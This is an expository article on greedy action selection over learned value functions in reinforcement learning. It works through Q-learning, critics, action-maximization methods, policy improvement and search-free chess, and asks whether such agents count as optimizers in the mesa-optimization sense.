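# Greedy Action Selection over a Learned Value Function: Is It Optimization, and of What?

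## Values, critics and the greedy rule

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from numerical rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward in the long run. Many agents look up or compute a score for every action available in the current situation, then take the action with the highest score. This rule is called greedy action selection, or argmax.

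An agent that acts greedily on a learned value function chooses each action by comparing a few numbers. From outside, it often seems to be trying to achieve something. An agent trained on a maze, for example, will walk to the exit from wherever it starts, even though the exit appears nowhere in the comparison. Whether such an agent is an optimizer, and if so what it optimizes, depends on what the numbers stand for, how training produces them, and what "optimizer" means.

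### States, returns and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that fixes, for each state $s$ and action $a$, how likely each next state $s'$ and reward $r$ are. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects them. The reward rule is part of the environment, so the agent can influence how much reward it receives by acting differently, but it cannot change the rule itself.

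What counts is the long-run total. The return from time $t$ is the sum of future rewards, each later one shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = r_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by 0.9, and the one after that by 0.81. A reward of 1 on every step forever then adds up to 10. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. What follows relies mostly on the second equality, which expresses the return from now as one reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

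A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ starting in $s$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$, even if $\pi$ would choose differently there, and following $\pi$ afterwards. Both values therefore depend on $\pi$, which is easy to forget when reading them from a table.

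The highest action values that any policy can reach, $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

The best expected return after taking action $a$ equals the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best action in the next state. This gives one equation for each state-action pair, and for a finite process with $\gamma$ below 1 the system has exactly one solution. A policy that is greedy with respect to that solution is optimal. Solving the system directly requires the transition probabilities and a manageable number of states, and backgammon, with about $10^{20}$ states, has far too many.

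### A five-cell corridor

A much smaller case allows exact numbers. Cells A, B, C, D and E lie in a row. The actions are left and right. Left in A leaves the agent in A. Entering E pays 1 and ends the episode, every other step pays 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. These are the optimal action values:

| Cell | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.729 | 0.6561 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.6561 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| D | 1 | 0.81 |

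The entry for right in D is $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$, because the step gives a reward of 1 and nothing follows. Right in C gives no reward and leads to D, where the best entry is 1, so its value is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

Moving left in A keeps the agent in A, so the entry depends on its own row: $Q^*(A,\text{left}) = 0.9 \times \max(Q^*(A,\text{left}), Q^*(A,\text{right}))$. If left had the larger value, the entry would equal 0.9 times itself and so would be zero, which is less than $Q^*(A,\text{right}) = 0.729$. So right has the larger value, and the entry is $0.9 \times 0.729 = 0.6561$.

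None of the entries for left is zero, because each is the value of taking one step left and then playing optimally. In B, C and D, going left adds two steps, one out and one back, so the value of left is 0.81 times the value of right. In A the agent bumps into the wall and loses only one step, so the factor is 0.9.

The greedy policy chooses the action with the larger number in each row, which is moving right in all four. From A, the agent reaches E in four steps and collects a return of $0.9^3 = 0.729$, which is the entry the table started with.

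An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has state values of about 0.275, 0.336, 0.472 and 0.712 in A to D, much lower than the optimal ones because it wastes so many moves. Action values computed from these are about 0.302 for right in A and 0.247 for left. Both underestimate what optimal play would earn by more than half. Right still has the higher value in A and in every other cell, so the greedy policy is the same, because the rule uses only the order of the numbers within a row.

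### The Q-learning update

An agent rarely has the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them and corrects a table of estimates from experience, one transition at a time:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Step by step:

1. In state $s$, take an action $a$. Usually this is the one with the highest current estimate, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it is a random one.
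2. Observe the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. Find the largest estimate in the row for $s'$, multiply it by $\gamma$ and add $r$. The result is the target.
4. Subtract the current estimate $Q(s,a)$ from the target. The difference is the temporal-difference error.
5. Add a fraction $\alpha$ of that error to $Q(s,a)$ and leave all other entries alone.

The method bootstraps because its target contains another estimate. It is also model-free because no component predicts $s'$; the agent observes $s'$ after acting.

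In the corridor, the agent starts with a table of zeros and $\alpha = 0.5$. On its first run, whatever path it takes, every target is zero until it steps from D into E, which raises the value of right in D to 0.5. If it then walks straight through from A, the step from C to D has a target of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so the value of right in C rises to 0.225, and the value of right in D rises to 0.75. On a third straight run, right in B gets its first positive value, about 0.101, while right in C reaches 0.45 and right in D reaches 0.875.

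Straight runs never update the column for left, so it would stay at zero. Half the table would then be wrong, even though the greedy policy would be optimal. For the whole table to converge to $Q^*$, every state-action pair has to keep receiving updates, and $\alpha$ has to shrink on a suitable schedule. The random actions in step 1 are there to keep every pair updated. They also get the agent started. A row of zeros is a tie, and a purely greedy program that broke ties in favour of left would push against the wall in A forever, with its values stuck at zero.

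Step 3 takes the maximum over all available next actions, regardless of which one the agent then takes, so the estimates approach the values of the greedy policy even while the agent follows a partly random one. In a standard textbook example, an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, falling off gives −100, and one action in ten is random. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and random actions occasionally send the agent over. Sarsa, a closely related method whose target uses the action the agent takes next, learns a longer route away from the cliff and earns more reward during training. If $\varepsilon$ gradually shrinks to zero, both end up on the shortest path.

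### Critics with and without an actor

A table has no room for all the images a video game can show. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces it with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one estimate per action. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, describes it as the first deep reinforcement learning algorithm to reach human-level performance across a broad set of tasks, namely Atari 2600 games. The update becomes a regression problem. As *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) sets it out, the agent stores its transitions in a replay buffer, and training fits the network to targets of the form

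$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

where $\theta^-$ are the weights of a time-delayed copy of the network. The copy matters because the targets would otherwise shift with every weight change. The buffer lets training mix old and new experience, so that it does not learn from a run of near-identical frames. One difference from the table remains: a weight change made for one state also moves the estimates for others. With a table and a network alike, the maximum over noisy estimates tends to come out too high, a tendency known as maximization bias.

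A learned function that estimates $V$ or $Q$ is called a critic. Agents in the DQN family learn only a critic, with no separate component to store the policy. Their policy is $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, so they compare the actions' $Q$ values again at every step.

Actor-critic agents add a second network, the actor, which maps the state directly to an action or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the actor toward actions the critic scores higher, and afterwards the actor can run alone. This suits continuous actions, such as the torques in a robot's joints, which cannot be listed and scored one by one. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) note that the field has tied each design closely to its own benchmark, DQN to Atari and the actor-critic method DDPG to the simulated bodies of MuJoCo. Their own agent, MR.Q, has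 separate value and policy networks, and they ran it on 118 environments of both sorts with a single set of hyperparameters. An actor can behave identically to a greedy agent, but it relies on scoring done during training, while the greedy agent scores the alternatives each time it acts.

Value-based agents are in commercial use. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026) describes a DQN that scores every available setting for each advertising campaign once a day. It then picks at random from the top-scoring settings, so it is only approximately greedy. Large language models are a major exception. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that value-based methods are not a main component of their training, because a network cannot feasibly score every possible output.

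### Optimizers and their objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it runs an internal search over a set of candidates, the search space, for those that do well on an objective function, and if that function is "explicitly represented" inside it. The search space may consist of outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar.

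Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search, though its designer did. An image classifier has low error because training searched for weights that gave low error, and the classifier itself generally does no optimizing. Learning algorithms are optimizers because they search over parameters, and planning algorithms are optimizers because they search over plans. A trained network can also be an optimizer. The paper's example is TreeQN, a Q-learning agent whose network searches a tree of predicted future states as part of computing its Q-values.

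A learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, can produce a network that is itself an optimizer. The paper calls the learning algorithm the base optimizer and the network the mesa-optimizer. This setup involves three kinds of objective.

The *base objective* is the criterion the base optimizer uses to select among possible systems. In reinforcement learning, according to the paper, this is generally the expected return. That needs a small qualification for a DQN, because gradient descent reduces the gap between the network's estimates and their bootstrapped targets. Expected return is involved indirectly, since in the exact, tabular case only the values of $Q^*$ close this gap everywhere.

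The *mesa-objective* is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to select among its own outputs. It is whatever criterion training found that performed well, not one that programmers wrote, and it can differ from the base objective without anyone noticing. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward there, and only a maze with blue doors would distinguish them. A trained system that is not an optimizer has no mesa-objective.

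A system's *behavioural objective* is what its behaviour appears to optimize. More formally, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, would recover. Even a brick has one, though it may be only a reward for doing what bricks do. In the corridor, always going right fits a reward of 1 for entering E and a reward of −1 for every step before the episode ends equally well. A one-line program that outputs "right" in every cell would produce the same path as the greedy agent with its table of eight numbers, so it would have the same behavioural objective. Whether either has a mesa-objective depends on how it chooses its moves internally.

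## How the highest-valued action is found

When an agent has only a few actions, the choice takes four steps:

1. The current state goes into the critic, or picks out a row of the table.
2. One forward pass, meaning a single run of the network from input to output, produces one number per action.
3. The program runs through the numbers and remembers the position of the largest.
4. The action at that position goes to the environment.

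In cell B of the corridor, the table holds 0.6561 for left and 0.81 for right, so the agent finds the higher value with one comparison. An Atari agent with the full set of 18 joystick positions needs 17 comparisons. The output layer lists every action, so the program doesn't have to propose actions, and it doesn't predict the next state or repeat any step. The agent takes the action with the exact highest estimate from the critic, though the estimates may be wrong.

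Tavakoli, Ghiassian and Rakićević (2024), in *Learning in Complex Action Spaces without Policy Gradients*, call this kind of critic "action-out" because it takes a state and outputs a value for every action. An "action-in" critic takes a state and one action and outputs a single value, so scoring ten actions takes ten passes. This makes it slower on short lists of actions, but it can handle continuous actions. It can also learn that similar actions have similar values, because the action passes through the network's layers along with the state. Most of the methods below need an action-in critic.

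### Looking one move ahead

A critic that estimates $V$ gives one number for the current state, which is not enough to compare actions. To choose, the agent needs a model that predicts where each action leads. It can then compute $r + \gamma V(s')$ for every action and take the one with the highest result, which is a one-ply search.

In the corridor, the optimal state values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for A to D, and 0 for E, where the episode ends. From B, left leads to A and scores $0.9 \times 0.729 = 0.6561$, while right leads to C and scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The agent has recomputed these entries of the $Q$ table by using the model twice. The reward term matters because, in D, an agent that compared only the values of the next cells would find 0 for E and 0.9 for C, and would move away from the exit. With the reward included, right scores 1 and left scores 0.81.

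The historical example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the program has about 20 legal moves to choose from after an average roll of the dice. For the position after each move, its network estimates the chances of four outcomes (either side winning, at the normal or the double stake), and the program plays the move with the highest expected outcome. It doesn't need to learn a model, because the rules determine the resulting position exactly. There is no reward until the game ends, so comparing these positions is enough to choose a move.

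The estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, and master-level play often depends on smaller differences. Tesauro attributes the program's strength to the similarity of the candidate positions. They all result from small changes to the same position, so the network misjudges them by about the same amount and the errors mostly cancel when the candidates are compared. Similarly, the coin-tossing agent's values in the corridor were far too low but still ranked the actions correctly.

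TD-Gammon 2.0 added a two-ply search, which also considers the opponent's reply. There are 21 possible dice combinations, each allowing about 20 moves, so a full two-ply search would score roughly $20 \times 21 \times 20 = 8{,}400$ positions for one decision. A third ply would raise that to about 3.5 million. Against top human players, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games and version 2.0 lost 7 over 38. Version 2.1 lost a single point over 40 games with the former world champion Bill Robertie. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the deeper search, because version 2.0 had also trained for much longer.

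### Drawing candidates and keeping the best

A continuous action space contains infinitely many actions, so they cannot all be evaluated. The simplest alternative is to draw $N$ candidate actions at random, score each with the critic and keep the best. This takes $N$ evaluations however large the action space is, but it only approximates the maximum.

If the $N$ draws are uniform, the chance that at least one lands among the best fraction $p$ of all actions is $1-(1-p)^N$. For the best 1%, this is 63% with 100 draws and over 99.99% with 1,000. But good actions can be much rarer than 1%. Suppose an action is good only if each of its components falls within the right tenth of its range. With two components, one action in a hundred is good. With six, one in a million is, and 1,000 draws have only about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

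Recent methods therefore draw candidate actions from a learned distribution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, Li, Zhou and Levine (2025) train a network to imitate a dataset of recorded behaviour, sample $N$ candidates from the network, and select the one the critic scores highest. Each candidate is a chunk of five consecutive actions, which the critic scores as a whole and the agent carries out without adjusting to new observations.

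Sampling this way also limits how far the agent strays from the data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most $\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$ between the chosen chunks and the imitated ones. This bound is zero for $N=1$, where the agent simply imitates, and about 2.5 for $N=32$. Raising $N` thus strengthens the maximization but lets the agent stray further from the data.

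On 25 simulated robot tasks, this agent reached an average success rate of 86% after further training in the environment, compared with 63% for a version that picked the best of $N$ single actions. Both used the same selection method, so the gain came from using chunks of actions, which pass reward information back to earlier steps faster during training and make exploration less jittery.

Committing to a chunk can lower the value an agent achieves, however. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) states that the optimal value of a chunk is at most the optimal value of its first action, $Q^*_c(s_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+h-1}) \le Q^*(s_t, a_t)$. An agent that can react after every step can still follow the chunk, or do something better if events turn out differently. In the corridor the two sides are equal for a chunk of moves to the right, because right is the best action wherever the agent ends up.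 The chunk's value is lower when events are random and the best next action depends on them.

*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (Li, Park and Levine, 2025) reduces this loss by scoring long chunks but committing only to their openings. One critic learns the value of a chunk of, say, 25 actions. A second critic takes only the opening, which is the first action or the first five, and learns the value of the best way to continue. Its training loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes its output towards the value of the better continuations in the data. At decision time the agent samples $N$ openings and takes the one that the second critic scores highest, so it maximizes only over openings because training has already handled the maximum over continuations.

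This method succeeded in 92% of attempts on a simulated task with four cubes, against 35% for the earlier method with equal chunk lengths. On the same task, Li, Park and Levine found that it needed about $N = 32$ candidates and did no better with 128. All the candidates come from a network that imitates the data, so drawing more probably adds little that is new.

Tavakoli and colleagues combine uniform sampling with learned guesses. For each action it takes, their agent, QMLE, scores 1,000 candidates: 900 drawn uniformly, 90 from a network that predicts good actions on a coarse grid with three settings per component, and 10 at or very near the output of a network that predicts a single best action. During training, both networks learn from the highest-scoring candidates, so later searches include better guesses.

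QMLE also takes a maximum over actions when it computes training targets, but it uses only 100 candidates there. Acting requires one maximization per step, while an update requires one for each of the 256 transitions in a batch, so 100 candidates mean 25,600 evaluations. A smaller search may also inflate the value estimates less.

### Searching in rounds

Instead of drawing all its candidates at once, an agent can use the scores of one batch to decide where to draw the next. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, did this for robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. An action consists of eight numbers, which cover the gripper's movement and rotation, opening and closing it, and ending the attempt. The critic takes a camera image and an action and estimates the value of that action for a successful grasp. To maximize it, the agent uses the cross-entropy method:

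1. Draw 64 candidate actions and score them.
2. Keep the best 6 and fit a Gaussian distribution to them.
3. Draw 64 new candidates from that Gaussian and score them.

Two rounds take 128 evaluations per decision. If the best six actions span half the range of each of an action's eight numbers, the second round covers that region about 256 times as densely as uniform sampling would. If the best six are split between two objects, the Gaussian centres on the gap between them. Kalashnikov and colleagues describe the method as moderately robust to such problems when actions have few dimensions.

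QT-Opt uses a two-round search both to choose actions and to compute training targets, with the targets computed on 1,000 parallel jobs. A critic with a restricted shape would make the maximum easy to calculate, but grasping doesn't fit such a shape, since reaching towards either of two objects can be good and reaching between them bad. The researchers judged a separate actor network too unstable for training on this scale. After about 580,000 recorded grasps and 28,000 more collected during final training, the robots succeeded in 96% of attempts on objects they had not trained on.

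The search can also run over sequences of actions, with a learned model predicting where each sequence leads. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examine an agent of this kind called TD-MPC2. It scores a sequence of $N$ actions by adding up the predicted rewards and the critic's value for the final predicted state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^N Q(s_N, \pi(s_N))$$

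The best sequences guide the next round of sampling. After the last round, the agent picks a sequence at random, with better-scoring ones more likely, and executes only its first action. It then repeats the search from the new state.

More searching does not guarantee a better choice, even with a perfect model and a perfect critic. Chang and colleagues show this with a chain of states where one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. A search that samples 1,000 random sequences of three actions has a 63% chance of including one that stays on the chain. With sequences of ten actions, the chance is about one in ten million. An agent that compared the ten $Q$ values in each state would never leave the chain. Practical systems keep their sequences short, often three steps, and use a trained policy to propose some of the candidates. Results still vary, as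 search helped TD-MPC2 on most tasks but made MR.Q, the agent of Fujimoto and colleagues, worse. Chang and colleagues attribute MR.Q's decline to overestimated values.

A neural critic that takes the action as input also allows a search without random candidates. The agent starts from some action, calculates how the critic's output would change with each component of it, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the output:

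$$a \leftarrow a + \eta \, \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. For a critic of the form $Q(s,a) = 1 - (a - 0.5)^2$ and $\eta = 0.25$, the action moves from 0 to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, halving its distance to the maximum at 0.5 with each step. The method needs few evaluations, but it only climbs toward a nearby local maximum. If there are several, the result depends on the starting action, and running the method from several starting actions multiplies the number of evaluations.

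### Doing the work in advance

All the procedures so far repeat their work at every decision. An actor moves that work into training. In the deterministic policy gradient, the basis of the DDPG method, the actor $\mu_\theta$ turns a state into one action, and training changes its weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)} \; \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)$$

The first factor, the same gradient as in the previous method, gives the change in the action that would raise the critic's score. The second converts that into a change in the actor's weights. Training therefore raises the critic's score in small steps across many states and stores the result in the actor. In the training target, $Q(s', \mu(s'))$ replaces the maximum over next actions.

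TD3 refines DDPG by training two critics and computing its targets from the lower of their two estimates. SAC, another common method, trains an actor to output a probability distribution over actions, with an objective that favors varied actions as well as a high $Q$. Even a perfectly trained SAC actor therefore spreads its choices around the maximum.

An actor trained by gradient steps can get stuck at a local maximum of the learned value function, as Tavakoli and colleagues showed in a small experiment. The task has a single step, two continuous action components and two reward peaks of different heights. The deterministic policy gradient settled on the lower peak under each of three exploration schemes, although its critic had learned the rewards accurately enough to identify the higher one. A simplified QMLE, which trains its actor on the best of a set of sampled actions, also got stuck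 when all the samples lay close to the current action. When the samples came from the whole action space, it found the higher peak every time. The critic was adequate in every case, so the failures came from the maximization.

On larger problems, QMLE matched or beat DDPG in 14 of the 16 simulated control tasks for which both had scores, with 10 to 100 times less experience. It performed about as well as DMPO, a stronger actor-based method, when actions had few components, but worse when they had many. Actions have up to 38 components in these tasks, and uniform draws rarely find good actions in a space that large, so most of the useful candidates there probably come from the two predictor networks. The scores for the other methods come from earlier publications, so small differences are hard to interpret.

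| Procedure | Candidates scored per decision | Model needed | Iterates | Critic consulted when acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading off a list (DQN) | every action, in one pass | no | no | yes |
| One-ply search (TD-Gammon 1.0) | about 20 positions | yes, the rules | no | yes |
| Best of $N$ (Li, Park and Levine) | about 32 openings | no | no | yes |
| Sampling with learned guesses (QMLE) | 1,000 actions | no | no | yes |
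| Cross-entropy method (QT-Opt) | 128 actions | no | yes, two rounds | yes |
| Search over sequences (TD-MPC2) | a batch of sequences per round | yes, learned | yes | yes |
| Gradient ascent on $Q$ | one action per step | no | yes | yes, with its gradient |
| Trained actor (DDPG, TD3, SAC) | none | no | no | no |

Research papers write "argmax" for nearly all of these methods, so the word covers anything from picking the larger of two numbers to running a numerical search that uses a model and takes several rounds.

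It can be hard to tell from performance which procedure an agent uses. Li, Zhou and Levine also built a variant of their agent in which a trained actor outputs a chunk of actions in one pass, without sampling or scoring. Before training in the environment, its success rate across the 25 tasks was 38%, against 52% for the version that picks the best of $N$. After that training, both reached 86%.

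## Where the foresight comes from

In cell A of the corridor, the reward is four moves away, and the greedy agent chooses its action by comparing 0.729 with 0.6561. A planner with a perfect model of the corridor but no value function would have to look four moves ahead. Two actions over four moves make $2^4 = 16$ sequences, and only one, moving right four times, reaches E. If the planner looked only three moves ahead, all eight sequences would earn zero and it would have no reason to prefer either direction. If the exit were twenty moves away, there would be over a million sequences.

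Many of these sequences pass through the same cells, though, and the best way to continue from C doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A planner that wrote down the best return for each action in each cell would need only eight numbers, which are the entries of the $Q$ table. The greedy agent can act without looking ahead because training has already computed and stored these returns.

### Carrying the reward back

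A backup is an update that recomputes a value from the values one step later. Suppose the table starts at zero and a program recomputes all eight entries together, over and over, putting the old entries into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation. This procedure is called value iteration, and each sweep carries the reward back by one step:

| Sweep | Entries that receive their final value |
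|---|---|
| 1 | right in D: 1 |
| 2 | right in C: 0.9 |
| 3 | right in B and left in D: 0.81 |
| 4 | right in A and left in C: 0.729 |
| 5 | left in A and left in B: 0.6561 |

After sweep $k$, the table holds the best return the agent can collect within $k$ moves. After three sweeps, both entries for A are still zero, the same tie that stopped the three-move planner. The fourth sweep sets the value of moving right in A to 0.729, which is what a search through all 16 four-move sequences would find. From then on, the greedy policy is correct in every cell.

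Q-learning makes the same kind of update one entry at a time, so the order of updates matters. On the straight runs described earlier, the reward's effect moved back one cell per run because the agent updated each cell before updating the next one. If the agent replayed a single run in reverse, from D to A, with a learning rate of 1, the effect would reach A in that one replay.

Single-step maxima can replace a maximum over whole sequences because a return splits into one reward plus the discounted rest:

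$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_4}\left(r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\gamma^3 r_4\right)=\max_{a_1}\Big(r_1+\gamma\max_{a_2}\big(r_2+\gamma\max_{a_3}(r_3+\gamma\max_{a_4} r_4)\big)\Big)$$

Each inner maximum depends only on the state the agent has reached, so a table can store it. When outcomes are random, an expectation appears at every level, and the inner maximum is taken over actions separately for each outcome.

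Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* that an agent with the optimal state values needs only a one-step search to find the action that is best in the long run, because those values already account for everything that can follow. If the agent has the optimal action values, it can skip even that search.

### Improving on a policy

A learned $Q$ is rarely optimal. It is often closer to the value of the policy the agent has been following, and in that case the greedy choice still helps because of the policy improvement theorem. For any policy $\pi$ and deterministic policy $\pi'$, if $Q^\pi(s,\pi'(s)) \ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state, then $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state. The greedy policy always meets this condition because $V^\pi(s)$ is an average of the values $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions $\pi$ might take, and the largest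 of these values is at least the average.

The proof applies the condition once per time step:

$$\begin{aligned}
V^\pi(s_0) &\le Q^\pi(s_0,\pi'(s_0)) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[r_1+\gamma V^\pi(s_1)\right]\\
&\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[r_1+\gamma Q^\pi(s_1,\pi'(s_1))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 V^\pi(s_2)\right]\\
&\le \dots \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\right] = V^{\pi'}(s_0)
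\end{aligned}$$

The leftover term $\gamma^n V^\pi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The conclusion applies to an agent that departs from $\pi$ at every step, even though the condition only concerns one that departs for a single step and then returns to $\pi$. If the greedy choice brings no gain in any state, $V^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so $\pi$ is optimal.

How much one round of improvement achieves depends on the policy that supplied the values. With the coin-tossing agent's values, a single round raises the return from A from 0.275 to 0.729, the optimum. An agent that always moves left gets no reward from any cell, so its only non-zero action value is the 1 for moving right in D. If ties go to left, the greedy policy changes only in D. Evaluating that new policy makes right better in C, and the agent in A doesn't move right until the fourth round. The coin-tosser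 needs only one round because it eventually reaches E from every cell, so its values favor right everywhere, while the always-left agent's values reflect the exit only in D.

### One step of Newton's method

The theorem guarantees that acting greedily on exact values does not make the policy worse, but it does not guarantee a large improvement. The control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas gives a reason to expect one in *Lessons from AlphaZero for Optimal, Model Predictive, and Adaptive Control* (2022). He shows that one-step lookahead amounts to a step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solving the tangent's equation.

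Write the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for state values as

$$(TV)(s)=\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

The optimal values solve $V = TV$. For a fixed policy $\mu$, the corresponding expression $T_\mu V$ has no maximum, so it is linear in $V$ apart from a constant. The solution of $V = T_\mu V$ is $V^\mu$, the value of following $\mu$. In each state, $TV$ is the largest of the values $T_\mu V$ over all policies, so its graph is the upper edge of a family of straight lines. The greedy policy for a learned estimate $\tilde V$ is the one whose line touches that edge at $\tilde V$, and this line serves as the tangent. Newton's method therefore solves $V = T_\mu V$ for the greedy $\mu$, which gives $V^\mu$, the return the agent gets by acting greedily on $\tilde V$.

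The coin-tosser's values underestimate A by 0.454. One sweep of value iteration raises the estimate to 0.302, which is still 0.427 too low, while the Newton step raises it to the correct value, 0.729. Both use the same one-step lookahead. The sweep applies it once to the values, while the Newton step gives the value of an agent that applies it again in every cell it enters.

Close to the solution, the error after a Newton step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. In a finite problem, the error is zero once the greedy policy is optimal. Looking $\ell$ steps ahead is the same Newton step from a better starting point, $\tilde V$ after $\ell-1$ sweeps of value iteration. From a poor starting point, the step can land far from the solution, and the loss caused by an imperfect critic then depends on which actions it values incorrectly.

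The argument carries over to action values, because the Bellman equation for $Q$ also contains a maximum and the greedy policy again supplies the tangent. An agent that only compares $Q$ values therefore also takes a Newton step. It lacks the exact information that a model brings to the comparison, because it learns its estimates of the immediate reward and the next state along with everything else.

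### Chess without search

Chess can be used to measure how much foresight a network can hold, because engines that search provide both the training labels and the benchmark. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the engine Stockfish 16 to label positions from 10 million online games. For every legal move in about 530 million positions, Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the percentage chance of winning, producing 15.3 billion values. This would have taken a single copy of the program about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers on the labels by ordinary supervised learning, with no rewards and no bootstrapping, so all the foresight in these networks came from Stockfish's search. Only 1.33% of the test puzzle positions had appeared in the training data.

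They compared three kinds of predictor, using small networks of 9 million parameters. The table gives Elo ratings relative to the weakest predictor. A 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten points to the opponent's one.

| Predictor | What it learns | How it picks a move | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | the chance of winning after a given move | scores every legal move and takes the highest | +492 | +252 |
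| State value | the chance of winning for the player to move | tries every legal move, scores the position for the opponent and takes the lowest | +257 | +264 |
| Move imitation | Stockfish's preferred move | takes the most probable move | 0 | 0 |

The state-value predictor needs the rules of chess for its one-ply search, while the action-value predictor needs only a list of legal moves. When trained on equal numbers of examples, the two played equally well, so choosing moves without a model of the game did not weaken play. The action-value predictor led in the other comparison because each position supplies roughly 30 action values to train on. Move imitation was about 250 points weaker even on equal data. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that much of this gap comes from training only on the best move, which gives the network no information about the others.

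Their largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, then played a tournament against AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same design. Both opponents normally use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. A policy network proposes moves for the search, and a value network evaluates positions.

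| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | one ply | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Action-value transformer | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network | one ply | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
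| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The transformer solved about as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, and it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess. Its rating against bots there was only 2299, so its rating against humans is a poor guide to its strength against engines. It trails the Stockfish version that labelled its data by 412 points, which gives it an expected score of roughly 9%. Adding 400 simulations to one-ply play with the value network raised Leela's rating by 440 points and AlphaZero's by 478. A good value function evidently stores a great deal of foresight, but search during play still adds a lot.

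The transformers also had trouble finishing games they were winning. The researchers had labelled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it took three moves or ten, so in an overwhelming position several moves got the same top score. In a game against a human, the version with 9 million parameters passed over a mate in three for a mate in five. The networks don't remember their previous moves and may switch to a different winning line each turn, so they can draw or even lose such games. When the five best moves all scored above 99%, the researchers therefore had Stockfish, an engine that searches, choose among them.

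The corridor has the same problem when $\gamma = 1$. Every entry of the optimal table is then 1, because the agent can always walk to E later. These values are correct, but an agent that breaks ties by going left never gets out. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left has a lower value because it delays the reward. Similarly, a chess critic would need to value a quick mate above a slow one.

Another weakness is that the input, a board position, doesn't show how often that position has occurred before. The third occurrence allows a draw, so the state is not fully Markov. The program checks whether the next move would trigger this rule and, if so, resets that move's value to 50%, but it cannot detect repetitions further ahead.

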